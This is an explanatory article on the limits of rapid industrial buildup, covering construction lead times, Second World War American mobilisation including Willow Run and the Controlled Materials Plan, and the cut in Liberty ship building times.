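# The fastest industrial buildups on record and the limits on construction time

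## What counts as building a factory quickly, and how long does it usually take?

An industrial buildup is a rapid expansion of the capacity to make goods such as ships, aircraft, cars, batteries or computer chips. The best-known examples come from the Second World War, when American car makers switched to making weapons and the Soviet Union moved whole factories east by rail, and from China this century. Economists and historians study these cases to learn what limits production when money is plentiful and the need is urgent. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have recently begun to study them too, because even if a machine could design and plan far better than people, building a factory would still take time for concrete to harden and presses to arrive.

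Some of that waiting has physical causes, and some comes from queues, permits and not knowing how to do the job. Separating the two requires dates, but the available dates often refer to different things.

### From decision to rated output

If a company decides to build a plant designed to make 100,000 electric motors a year, construction does not start for the first months. *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2025) lists the phases that Dodge Data & Analytics, an American firm that tracks building projects, uses for this period. During preplanning, the project is only a concept. Planning generally begins once the owner has hired an architect. The last approvals come during final planning, and contractors then bid for the work. Public hearings and zoning decisions also take place during these months.

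Groundbreaking is the start of physical work on the site. Crews level the land, lay foundations and put up the structure. The company has meanwhile ordered its presses, winding machines and ovens. A machine's lead time is the time between ordering it and receiving it. Technicians install the equipment and then commission it, which means testing and adjusting it until it runs as intended. First output is the production of the first saleable motor. The ramp is the period after that, when production rises, often with setbacks, to the plant's rated output of 100,000 motors a year.

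These steps overlap, so their durations do not add up to the total time. Suppose the building takes 10 months from groundbreaking, the largest press takes 14 months from order to delivery, and installation and commissioning take another 4. If the company orders the press on the day of groundbreaking, first output comes in month 18. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before, and here it consists of the press delivery, installation and commissioning. A second shift of builders could finish the building in 6 months instead of 10, but first output would still come in month 18.

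If the company instead orders the press six months before groundbreaking, the press arrives in month 8, the building is ready in month 10, and first output comes in month 14. The project is now four months faster counted from groundbreaking, but two months slower counted from the press order, at 20 months instead of 18. A company could therefore set a record for time from groundbreaking to first output by delaying groundbreaking.

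The press's lead time consists of queue time, when the order waits behind other customers' orders, and fabrication time, when the maker is producing the machine. Of the 14 months, nine might be queue and five fabrication. A rich or well-connected buyer can jump a queue, though only by pushing somebody else back, while fabrication may include heating and cooling that can't be sped up by paying more. Queues also grow when everyone builds at once. Zarnowitz (1973), in *Indicators and Stages of Investment in Plant and Equipment*, argued that the lag between order and delivery should lengthen late in an economic expansion, as the makers of capital goods (goods used to make other goods) run short of capacity and unfilled orders pile up. Long lead times also cause problems at the design stage. The Project Production Institute's *Consequence of Lead Time on Capital Project Outcomes* describes data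 centre owners who have to fix capacity before they know demand, because the equipment takes so long to arrive, and who then buy too much.

### One car plant, two clocks

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is a standard example of a factory built quickly, but two recent works on automated production give different times for it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give 8 months from groundbreaking to trial production. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, gives 168 days but does not say which events mark the start and finish.

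Most of the apparent gap of two and a half months probably comes from counting in different units. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020), a list from the Project Management Institute, a professional body, gives 168 *working* days from permitting to final electrical work. That is nearly 34 weeks, or a little under eight months, at five days a week, and about six and a half months at six days a week. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites the figure as an example of "about six months of construction", which fits 168 calendar days and so may understate the time. Even where the totals agree, the two periods end at different points. PMI's ends when the electrical work is finished and the other ends when cars come off the line in trial production, so neither includes the time needed to reach rated output.

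### The ordinary yardsticks

Construction time is just as difficult to measure in research on ordinary projects, but the definitions are at least documented. *The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) uses dates from newspapers and trade journals for new plants built by companies in Compustat, a database of mostly American listed firms. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) uses a commercial database of Indian projects that includes railways, canals and offices as well as factories.

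Two American studies measure only planning time. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) covers offices, hotels, shops and warehouses, and *From Plans to Starts* (Brandsaas, Kurtzman and Nichols, 2025) covers manufacturing plants. The US Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* measures only construction time, since owners report the work done each month from start through completion, according to the bureau's *Construction Length of Total Time Statistics Methodology*.

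| Source | Sample | Clock | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koeva Brooks | New plants of listed firms | Announcement to end of construction | About 2 years in most industries |
| Fernandes and Rigato | 42,691 completed Indian projects of all kinds | Announcement to completion | Median 2.5 years, mean about 3.5; one in ten takes 10 years or more |
| Millar and colleagues | 82,303 US commercial projects, 1999–2010 | Start of architect's planning to start of construction | Mean 17 months; over 28 when weighted by cost |
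| Brandsaas and colleagues | US manufacturing projects since 2019 | Start of planning to start of construction | Under a year for about 75 percent, by value |
| Census Bureau | US private manufacturing projects completed 2024–25 | Start to end of construction | Mean 11.3 months; 18.4 for $10–99.9 million; 27.7 for $100 million or more |

Two years from announcement to finished building is a fair yardstick for a new factory in a rich country. Millar and colleagues cite a 1960 survey by Mayer in which new industrial plants and additions to existing ones took a similar time, 22 months, of which 7 were planning and 15 were construction. For factories today, Denain and Rivière give two years or more in most Western countries, compared with 10 to 12 months in China and 6 to 9 at best. The 17 months of planning should not be added to any of these figures, because it applies to offices and shops.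 Factories seem to be planned faster, although the records that Brandsaas and colleagues used begin in 2019 and so cut off some of the longest cases.

The sources appear to conflict on whether larger factories take longer to build. Koeva Brooks found that lead times were generally insensitive to size, while in the Census figures the largest factories take more than twice as long as the average. These findings could both be true if size has a weak effect, as it does in the Indian data. There, a project that costs 1 percent more takes 0.18 percent longer, so a project ten times as expensive takes about one and a half times as long (10^0.18 ≈ 1.5). An effect that weak would be hard to see among plants of roughly similar size, and plants that get into the trade press are seldom tiny. It also means that builders of large plants do much more at once, since a project ten times as expensive spends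 nearly seven times as much per month.

The causes are easier to infer from planning times. Average planning time is around a year in most large Californian cities, about double that of a typical large city in Texas, according to Glancy and colleagues. After controlling for building size and type, Millar and colleagues found that planning took nearly ten months longer in the counties with the most expensive houses than in those with the cheapest, and they link such differences to local regulation. A warehouse is no harder to design in one state than in another. Much of the planning time included in the two years is therefore institutional, and an actor with the power to set permits aside could remove it without better engineering.

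### Speed as a choice

Economic models of investment have mostly treated construction time as a technical constant. Fernandes and Rigato tested that assumption in India, where the central bank began auditing commercial banks in 2015 and made them set aside more money against bad loans, which left them with less to lend. If construction time were purely technical, how much a company depended on the affected banks should have made no difference to when it finished projects already under way.

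Companies more exposed to the credit squeeze started fewer new projects but finished existing ones sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the chance that an ongoing project would be completed in a given period by 6 percent and lowered new starts by 7.5 percent. The proposed explanation is that a plant earns nothing until it is complete. When borrowing becomes expensive, owners hurry nearly finished plants because they are the quickest source of cash, and delay projects that have barely begun. Consistent with this, projects close to completion sped up and new ones slowed down.

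So ordinary companies build only as fast as it pays to, which is slower than they could. In the model, each further month saved costs more than the last. Fernandes and Rigato illustrate this with the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock and the cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million, though haste may not explain the whole overrun. They also found that a project's industry accounts for only 30 percent of the variation in building times. Companies' choices don't explain all the rest, since two steel plants can also differ technically. The 6 percent effect is evidence that firms can speed up construction somewhat, but it doesn't show how much a government at war could.

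### Learning after the doors open

None of the yardsticks in the table includes the ramp. One reason a ramp takes time is that the people in a new plant are doing most things for the first time, and engineers describe the improvement that follows with a learning curve:

hours for unit *n* = hours for unit 1 × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* counts every unit made so far and *b* sets how steeply the hours fall. On an "80 percent curve", each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per unit to 80 percent of their previous level. That requires 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, so *b* is about 0.32. If unit 1 takes 1,000 hours of labour, the hours fall as follows.

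| Unit | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 × 0.8 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,000 × 0.8² | 640 |
| 8 | 1,000 × 0.8³ | 512 |

The first 200 hours of savings took one extra unit, the next 160 took two more, and the next 128 took another four. Each further saving takes more and more units, which is why learning saves so much time on products made in long identical series, such as the wartime cargo ships for which economists later estimated curves of this kind. A factory is usually closer to the first unit, because its owner may have built only two or three others, seldom from the same drawings.

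The formula describes labour hours, not calendar time. The eighth unit needs about half the labour hours of the first, but if each unit has to spend three days in a curing oven, that time stays the same. A learning curve also shows only a correlation. Tools improve, crews grow and time passes as cumulative output rises, so a curve fitted to production records includes their effects in the estimated effect of experience.

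### What a record can prove

Any list of the fastest projects leaves out those that someone tried to rush and then gave up, and there may be many. Glancy and colleagues found that developers abandon nearly half of American commercial projects during planning, but finish over 99 percent of those that reach construction. Koeva Brooks found delay or abandonment at only 9 percent of firms, but companies tend to announce plants to the newspapers after the doubtful stage has passed. Fernandes and Rigato acknowledge that their Indian durations come only from completed projects. The outcome of about 30 percent of all projects in the database is unknown, and others were still under way when the data ended in March 2022. Slow projects are more likely to be missing, so the true distribution probably has an even longer tail.

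This weakens the lessons that people draw from records. If every project on the list ran three shifts a day, that may be why they were fast, or three shifts may be equally common among rushed projects that finished late. Finding out would require a comparison with the late projects, but people rarely write histories of those.

Chance also affects construction times. They vary widely, so the fastest of a thousand plants will take far less time than the average even if its builders had no special knowledge. As an example of this gap, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is more typical. A planner who treats 122 days as the normal result of enough money and determination is assuming that good weather, a suitable site and available equipment can be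 had on demand.

A record can also make the shortest possible construction time seem longer than it is. It proves that a project can be finished in a certain time, but it does not prove that nobody could finish it sooner. The builders may have stopped hurrying once saving another week cost more than it was worth, or they may have waited a month for a transformer because another customer's order came first. Even a minimum set by a physical process, such as curing or cooling, applies only to a given design and method. A builder who bolts together a steel frame does not have to wait for concrete columns to harden, though the foundations still need time.

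## How fast did the United States convert to war production?

During the Second World War the United States turned an economy that made few weapons into the largest arms producer in the world. Monthly munitions output peaked in late 1943. That was about two years after Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but three and a half years after the buildup began in earnest in May 1940, when Germany invaded France and President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year.

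### Output from 1939 to 1944

In 1939 American factories built roughly 2,000 military aircraft and very few tanks. The table gives output for the next five years, with the multiple of the previous year in brackets. The munitions figures are War Production Board estimates, reproduced in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). The Board was the civilian agency that oversaw the war economy from January 1942. The aircraft figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of US Army Air Forces statistics, and the tank figures are rounded Army totals.

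| Year | Munitions, $ billion at 1943 costs | Military aircraft | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 6,028 | 330 |
| 1941 | 8.5 (3.0×) | 19,445 (3.2×) | 4,050 (12×) |
| 1942 | 31.6 (3.7×) | 47,675 (2.5×) | 25,000 (6.2×) |
| 1943 | 56.4 (1.8×) | 85,433 (1.8×) | 29,500 (1.2×) |
| 1944 | 61.3 (1.1×) | 95,272 (1.1×) | 17,600 (0.6×) |

American tank output grew fastest while it was small, and it fell in 1944 because the Army had cut its orders. In their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière use 4.47 times a year as the wartime growth rate for American tanks. That matches the average for 1940 to 1943, when output rose about 89-fold (4.47³ ≈ 89), but output did not grow at that rate in any single year. Applying the rate to an industry that already makes tens of thousands of units assumes that it can grow as fast as a much smaller one.

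Aircraft numbers understate the growth in production because the aircraft got bigger. Trainers fell from nearly half of the aircraft built in 1941 to 8 percent in 1944, while heavy bomber production rose from 318 to 15,173.

Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, fitted S-shaped curves to the war production of several great powers and found that American production rose most steeply, though not by much. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history that rejects the word "miracle", lists the country's unusual advantages as abundant raw materials, good transport, a large skilled workforce and two oceans that kept bombers away.

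### Preparation before Pearl Harbor

Foreign orders started the expansion. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 aircraft from American companies and spent $72 million on American aircraft factories. French money doubled the floor space of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The American government then took over most of the financial risk. It let companies write off new plants against tax over 5 years instead of 20, and its Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories and leased them to manufacturers. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, had been criticized for expanding too slowly. It built new plants once government contracts offered good profits at little risk, and its production tripled between 1941 and 1943, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff.

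Aircraft output grew faster before Pearl Harbor than after it. Monthly deliveries rose from 255 in January 1940 to 2,128 in November 1941, doubling about every seven months. Over the following year they rose to 4,815, a doubling about every ten months.

Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, stresses that by the time of the attack the United States had produced only one in twelve of the war's aircraft and done barely 5 percent of its defence spending. But finished goods are a poor measure of preparation, since a factory under construction delivers nothing. The plant-by-plant figures in *Aircraft and Equipment* show that nearly all the aircraft of 1942 came from plants that were already producing in 1941. Plants that had delivered no aircraft in 1941 contributed only about 2 percent of the 1942 total and about 18 percent of the 1943 total,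 and construction of at least one of them, Ford's bomber plant, had begun before the attack. The established plants went on adding buildings, tools and shifts during 1942, and the figures don't show how much of this expansion their owners had planned before the attack and how much was a response to it.

Pearl Harbor had a greater effect on the production of other weapons. Total munitions output grew faster in 1942 than in 1941. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found a statistical break in January 1942, in the total and in most categories, after which monthly increases in output were much larger.

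### Converting the car industry

The car companies had the country's most experience of mass production, but cars were selling well in 1941. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, manufacturers were generally reluctant to give up civilian work. So at first, car makers did defence work in new or separate buildings and kept making cars on their main lines. The government ordered cuts in car output during 1941 and stopped civilian car production in February 1942.

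Managers could then clear the production lines. They stored the dies and machines that fitted only cars and kept the general-purpose presses and machine tools. They also ordered special tools for the new product, but the queue for these was long. Engineers redrew parts for mass production, and instructors trained the workers. Output began to rise only after all this.

How much equipment manufacturers could reuse depended on the product. Military trucks could be built on existing civilian lines, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest this is one reason vehicle output shows no break after Pearl Harbor. By contrast, when Ford began making Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, it already had only about 10 percent of the tools it needed.

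Even switching from one car model to another could stop a factory for months. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A, its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927, an example from Field that Rockoff (2025) repeats in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. Today a full retooling of an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière.

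Car companies eventually made more than half of the roughly 800,000 aircraft engines built during the war. They contributed mostly managers, trained workers, floor space and suppliers, because so many of the machines had to be new. Only two delivered complete aircraft in large numbers. General Motors' Eastern division built about 13,400 fighters and light bombers for the navy, and Ford built 6,792 heavy bombers, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*.

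### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford built its B-24 bombers in a new plant on undeveloped land at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, rather than converting an existing one. The Californian company Consolidated had designed the four-engined plane. In a memoir quoted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, recalls that he sketched the plant's layout in a single night in a hotel and promised one bomber an hour.

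| Date | Event | Months from groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| 4 December 1941 | Builders pour the last concrete for the airfield | 7½ |
| May to September 1942 | First aircraft (accounts differ) | 13 to 17 |
| End of 1942 | 24 aircraft delivered in total | 20 |
| April 1944 | 453 aircraft in one month | 36 |

The dates for the first aircraft probably differ because some accounts count the first one assembled and others the first one finished in normal production. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* puts the first aircraft within 14 months of groundbreaking. At the peak, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, two nine-hour shifts worked six days a week and built the 453 aircraft in 468 hours. This was about one bomber per working hour, the rate Sorensen had sought. His memoir claims that the plant took two years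 to build and met its schedule, which is hard to reconcile with 24 deliveries by the end of 1942.

Construction caused little of the delay. The airfield was ready three days before Pearl Harbor, but the plant still lacked tools, final drawings and workers.

Tooling took a huge effort because Ford wanted to stamp aircraft parts as it stamped car parts. The B-24 had 1,225,000 parts and needed more than 30,000 metal dies, the number needed for eight or nine changes of car model, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. Nine hundred people worked day and night to design the critical tools. Consolidated's drawings covered only about 80 percent of the aircraft and were inconsistent in places, so Ford redrew everything, expanding 7,500 drawings to more than 20,000.

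Meanwhile the design kept changing. The Washtenaw Voice counts eight official changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and later ones sometimes halted production. A die stamps only one shape, though it does so cheaply, so each change could make expensive tools useless or force a new sequence of work. Combat was showing what the aircraft lacked, and the Air Forces would not freeze the design. As a compromise, the aircraft industry let factories build a fairly standard model and send it to a separate modification centre for the latest changes. These centres were so inefficient that fitting a part could take hundreds of hours, compared with minutes in a factory.

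Planning for housing failed because Ford, the federal government and several local officials had assumed that workers would commute to a plant in the countryside. The federal government did not approve a reduced housing scheme until August 1942, and then changed it to temporary buildings. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943, by which time the plant employed about 37,000 people. In April 1943 Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers.

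More planning could have shortened most of these delays. None had a minimum length set by a physical process like curing or cooling, though cutting dies takes time even with perfect drawings.

Once the plant was running, its output tripled from 1,291 aircraft in 1943 to 3,991 in 1944, although employment never exceeded about 42,000. Part of that gain came from Ford handing work to other companies, so the increase overstates how much the remaining workers had learned.

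It is less clear whether the heavy tooling was worth the wait. Consolidated's older plant in San Diego delivered 1,123 B-24s in 1942, when Ford's Willow Run plant delivered 24. Willow Run was well ahead in 1944, but its cumulative total did not pass San Diego's until 1945. Other new bomber plants also started slowly. Consolidated's new Fort Worth plant delivered 50 aircraft in 1942 and 1,233 in 1943, so Ford's inexperience with aircraft can't be the main explanation for Willow Run's slow start.

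The Detroit tank arsenal was quicker. Chrysler broke ground for it in September 1940 and completed a first tank in April 1941, about seven months later, while the building was still unfinished. The first tanks were pilot models, so this makes the arsenal look somewhat faster than it was. Series production followed that summer, and by late 1942 the arsenal was making several hundred tanks a month. A tank has far fewer parts than a bomber and still works if it is slightly overweight, so the job was closer to what a car company already knew. Chrysler had also started seven months earlier than Ford, when other weapons plants were ordering fewer machine tools.

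### Was the military programme possible?

By early 1942 the armed services were ordering more than the country could make. *Full Tide of War*, part of the US Bureau of the Budget's official history, reports that their programmes for the year came to about $60 billion, while the War Production Board estimated that about $40 billion was feasible. The Board's Planning Committee, chaired by the economist Robert Nathan, argued that the programmes were too large. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, led the committee's programme analysis.

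*The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) describes their method as an analysis of national product and the labour force. In outline, they estimated how much the whole economy could produce with the available workers, subtracted civilian needs, and compared the remainder with the military plans. In October 1942 Nathan reported that the programmes for 1943 added up to $115 billion, which he considered impossible. National output in 1943 was about $191 billion, so the services were asking for 60 percent of it. War spending peaked at 45 percent of output in 1944, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's figures.

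The generals suspected civilians of lacking determination. That charge did not fit Nathan well, because Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* had described him that same year as an "all-out expansionist". Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, regarded civilian control of mobilisation as a left-wing plot, according to HistoryNet. Some officials defended impossible targets as an incentive.

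Nathan's committee answered that excessive orders reduced useful output. A tank needs an engine, a gun and a radio at the same time, but when there are too many orders, factories get ahead on the easy items and fall behind on the hard ones. *Full Tide of War* describes shipyards holding steel that they could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort vessels. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, shut down for short periods because they ran out of materials.

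The military services accepted cuts to their plans in stages. The Army reduced its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what it received. Production in 1942 exceeded the economists' feasibility estimate by about 10 percent but was still far below the original programme.

### Dividing up steel, copper and aluminium

Even with a smaller total, the government had to decide who got which steel. It had begun with priority ratings, under which a factory had to fill an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2, and so on. The ratings did not limit how much anyone could order. Officials had an incentive to give their own contracts the top rating, and contractors passed it on to their suppliers. Soon so many orders were rated A-1 that the rating was only a "hunting license", in Landon-Lane and Rockoff's phrase. In November 1941 the government split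 A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added even higher ratings.

Its next attempt, the Production Requirements Plan, asked each manufacturer to report its stocks and needs so that Washington could allot materials plant by plant. The plan became compulsory for about 10,000 larger war contractors in October 1942, but the staff could not cope with the detail.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium:

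1. Agencies such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission estimated how much of each metal they needed. There were seven agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
2. The War Production Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount for the quarter.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the metal among its main contractors.
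4. Each contractor passed numbered allotments, in effect ration tickets, to its subcontractors, who presented them to the mills.

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted about 85 percent of that request, and the agencies passed 15.9 million tons on to contractors. Officials could not increase an allotment, as they could a priority rating, just because they thought a job was urgent.

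Many historians have credited the plan with rescuing war production, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to have done so. It began as a trial in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime maximum. Copper production had peaked in June, and aluminium production peaked in October. The agencies did not pass on all their allotments, which suggests that the metals were no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the weapons came when they did mainly because plants take time to build, and firms and workers rushed into war production for profits and wages much as people had once rushed to California for gold.

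The timing rules out a large effect from the ration tickets, but it is weaker evidence about the programme cuts, which came in 1942, before the steepest part of the rise was over. The gold rush comparison also omits much of the compulsion, since the government had closed the civilian car market. By 1943 many programmes were shorter of components than of metal. A shipyard with enough steel could still be waiting for valves or turbines, and the Board had to start separately approving delivery schedules for the scarcest parts.

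### Did manufacturing become more productive?

The traditional view is that Americans learned to make weapons so efficiently that the war left industry permanently stronger. The economist Robert Gordon holds a version of it, as Field notes in an earlier paper. Field himself argues that manufacturing productivity fell. He measures total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from its labour and capital combined:

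productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) found that manufacturing productivity fell 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. From 1941 to 1945 it fell 5.1 percent a year, or nearly a fifth in total.

The figures for munitions alone are completely different. On an index with September 1943 at 100, output per munitions worker rose from 13 in September 1940 to 27 a year later, 79 in September 1942 and 113 by the end of 1944. Some of this increase came from learning. But the early figures are also unusually low, because in 1940 and 1941 companies were hiring ahead of demand and experienced workers were busy training recruits.

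Both results can be true because they use different baselines. Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. Suppose a factory's efficiency drops from 100 to 30 when it switches from tractors to tanks, then climbs to 75 as the workers learn. Its managers will remember efficiency rising to two and a half times its low point, although the factory is still less efficient than before the switch.

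Frequent product changes make productivity comparisons harder. The B-29 bomber cost on average about three times as much as the B-24, so whether productivity held up or fell depends on whether a B-29 was worth three B-24s or only two. No market price could settle this, and Field points out that government statisticians assumed that munitions prices had not changed. His own wartime estimates have a similar weakness because he adjusts for inflation using the prices of consumer goods, even though munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944. He considers it safer to compare 1941 with 1948 because both were essentially peacetime years.

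That comparison depends heavily on whether one counts the war plants. Output per hour hardly grew between 1941 and 1948, while capital grew by 6.75 percent a year. Government-owned factories were equal to 8 percent of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 percent in 1948. Excluding them lowers capital growth by about 2.9 percentage points a year and reduces the fall in productivity from 1.4 percent a year to about 0.5 percent. Much of the measured decline therefore reflects factories built for weapons the country no longer wanted, rather than workers getting worse at their jobs.

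Field's case against lasting benefits is stronger than his exact figures for the war years. Much of what people learned applied to only one product, and they stopped making most of those products in 1945. But the gains within each product matter more for the speed of a buildup, and they were largest where a factory could repeat the same design for a long time. Bomber plants seldom could, because the design kept changing, but yards building standard cargo ships came much closer to doing so.

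## How did American shipyards cut the building time of a Liberty ship?

The Liberty ship was a slow, plain cargo ship, 441 feet long, that could carry about 10,800 tons. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of the standard version during the war, plus 119 variants such as tankers and colliers. The economist Peter Thompson calls this by far the largest production run of a single ship design in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997). The design changed little during production, unlike that of Ford's bomber.

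In 1936, the United States had only ten yards for ocean-going ships of 400 feet or more, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* (1943). Together they had 46 berths, the slipways where shipbuilders assemble a hull before launching it for fitting-out. A British mission that came to order 60 cargo ships in the autumn of 1940 soon concluded that somebody would have to build new yards first. One of these, the California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles, known as Calship, broke ground in January 1941 and delivered its first ship 13 months later.

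### From 240 days to about 40

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days to build. Workers at the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore laid its keel, the first piece of the hull, on 30 April 1941. They launched it after 150 days and spent another 94 fitting it out, according to Shipbuilding History.

The Maritime Commission, the government agency that ran the programme, expected each ship to take 105 days when it signed the first contracts. Ships delivered in January 1942 took 241 days on average, and those delivered in September took 71 (Nelson Evening Mail, *More Liberty Ships*, 1942). The average fell to 56 days in November (Northern Advocate, *Shipbuilding Record*, 1942) and to 42 by the middle of the war (Maritime Reporter, 2014).

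The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* tracked the same improvement from ship to ship within each yard. These are its averages for the nine yards that had delivered at least 100 Liberty ships by October 1944. Only four of those yards had reached 200.

| Place in a yard's sequence | Yards | Labour hours per ship | Days from keel laying to delivery |
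|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 1,067,000 | 205 |
| 41–50 | 9 | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91–100 | 9 | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191–200 | 4 | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291–300 | 4 | 384,000 | 36 |

Across all yards, hours per ship fell 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944. Individual yards improved more than this average shows, because new yards kept joining and their first ships took longer to build.

The four largest yards still differed widely. The Bureau identified them only by letter, but their ship counts match those of known yards, so its averages can be compared with Thompson's figures for first and last ships.

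| Yard | Standard Liberty ships | Hours, first ship | Hours, average | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond No. 2, California | 351 | 1,164,000 | 413,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Oregon, Portland | 330 | 1,058,000 | 438,000 | 253 | 25 |
| Calship, Los Angeles | 306 | 1,735,000 | 559,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 384 | 1,199,000 | 566,000 | 244 | 40 |

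Bethlehem-Fairfield's last Liberty ship took 61 percent fewer labour hours to build than its first, but 84 percent fewer days. Days fell further because the yard had more people working on each ship at once and did more of the work before laying the keel, which was when the count of days began. Labour hours are therefore the better measure of how much easier the job had become.

### Taking work off the berth

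The design came from Britain. The mission had brought plans by J. L. Thompson & Sons of Sunderland for a cargo ship with an old-fashioned piston steam engine and a speed of about 11 knots (Bourneuf, 1990, *Workhorse of the Fleet*). General engineering works could make this kind of engine, which left the turbines for warships. The American version used standard structural parts and carried only essential equipment.

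Most American yards also welded the hull instead of riveting it. To rivet two plates together, workers have to punch, drill and ream rows of holes and then line them up exactly. Welders only have to melt the edges together. Even so, a Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour.

The greatest change was in where people worked. A yard's output depends mainly on how many berths it has and how long each ship occupies one:

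launches per year = berths × 365 / days each ship occupies a berth

The *Patrick Henry* occupied its berth for 150 days, a pace at which one berth could launch 2.4 ships a year. In September 1942 the Oregon yard, which had 11 berths at its peak, delivered 11 ships that had taken an average of 42 days to build. If all 11 berths were in steady use, each ship occupied one for about 30 days and spent the other 12 in the water. At that rate, each berth could launch about 12 ships a year, five times as many as at the *Patrick Henry*'s pace.

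The yards built most of the hull elsewhere to free the berths. Steel arrived on the landward side of the yard and went through a large fabrication area, where workers welded it into sections such as bulkheads, pieces of deck and parts of the double bottom. Rail wagons or cranes carried the sections to the berth. Workers could turn a section on the ground so that each joint lay flat, which made hand welding easier, let them use automatic machines and left less overhead welding to do inside the cramped hull.

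The size of a section depended on the cranes. Most yards had cranes that could lift 20 tons, but the Bureau found that the yards that used the fewest hours could lift 80 tons, which let workers finish a whole deckhouse on land before anyone laid the keel. These yards generally stood on waste land with room for fabrication shops beside the berths.

The work also had to suit beginners, because nearly all the workers were new. American shipyards employed 168,000 people in June 1940 and 1.72 million in December 1943. Yards split the old shipbuilding trades into narrow jobs, so a recruit could learn to make one kind of weld without learning the rest of the trade. At the Oregon yard, women made up 30 percent of the workforce, according to Shipbuilding History's *Oregon Shipbuilding*.

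Equipment seems to explain much of the difference in productivity between yards. Thompson compared four yards with above-average productivity and three with below-average productivity. The more productive yards averaged 41 tons of crane capacity and about 44,500 square feet of fabrication floor per berth, compared with 27 tons and 27,700 square feet at the others. But some of the extra equipment may have been a result of higher productivity, because the Commission preferred to send new contracts and equipment to yards that were already doing well.

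Late equipment slowed work at the South Portland yard in Maine, which laid its first keel in September 1941. By early January the yard had received five of its seven planned cranes and only three were working, so managers could not use much of the assembly area, and workers were building two of the four ships largely by hand welding. A 1942 memorandum, *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, ranked the yards by how much of their contracts they had completed, with Calship and Oregon first and South Portland last.

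### The *Robert E. Peary*

At 12:01 a.m. on 8 November 1942, workers at Richmond No. 2 laid the keel of the SS *Robert E. Peary*. They launched the ship 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes later, after assembling 250,000 parts that weighed about 14 million pounds, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days, 15 hours*.

The Richmond yard welded much of the ship into large sections before laying the keel, then joined them in under five days. Richmond's Liberty ships took 413,000 labour hours on average. Fitting that many hours between keel laying and launch would have required about 3,700 people working on one hull at every moment, day and night.

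After the launch, fitting-out and sea trials took another three days, and the yard delivered the ship 7 days, 14 hours and 32 minutes after keel laying, according to *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched* (Rickard, 2025). Some accounts date the *Peary*'s departure, fully loaded, to that same week, but others date it to 22 November, two weeks after keel laying. The earlier date is probably the delivery date.

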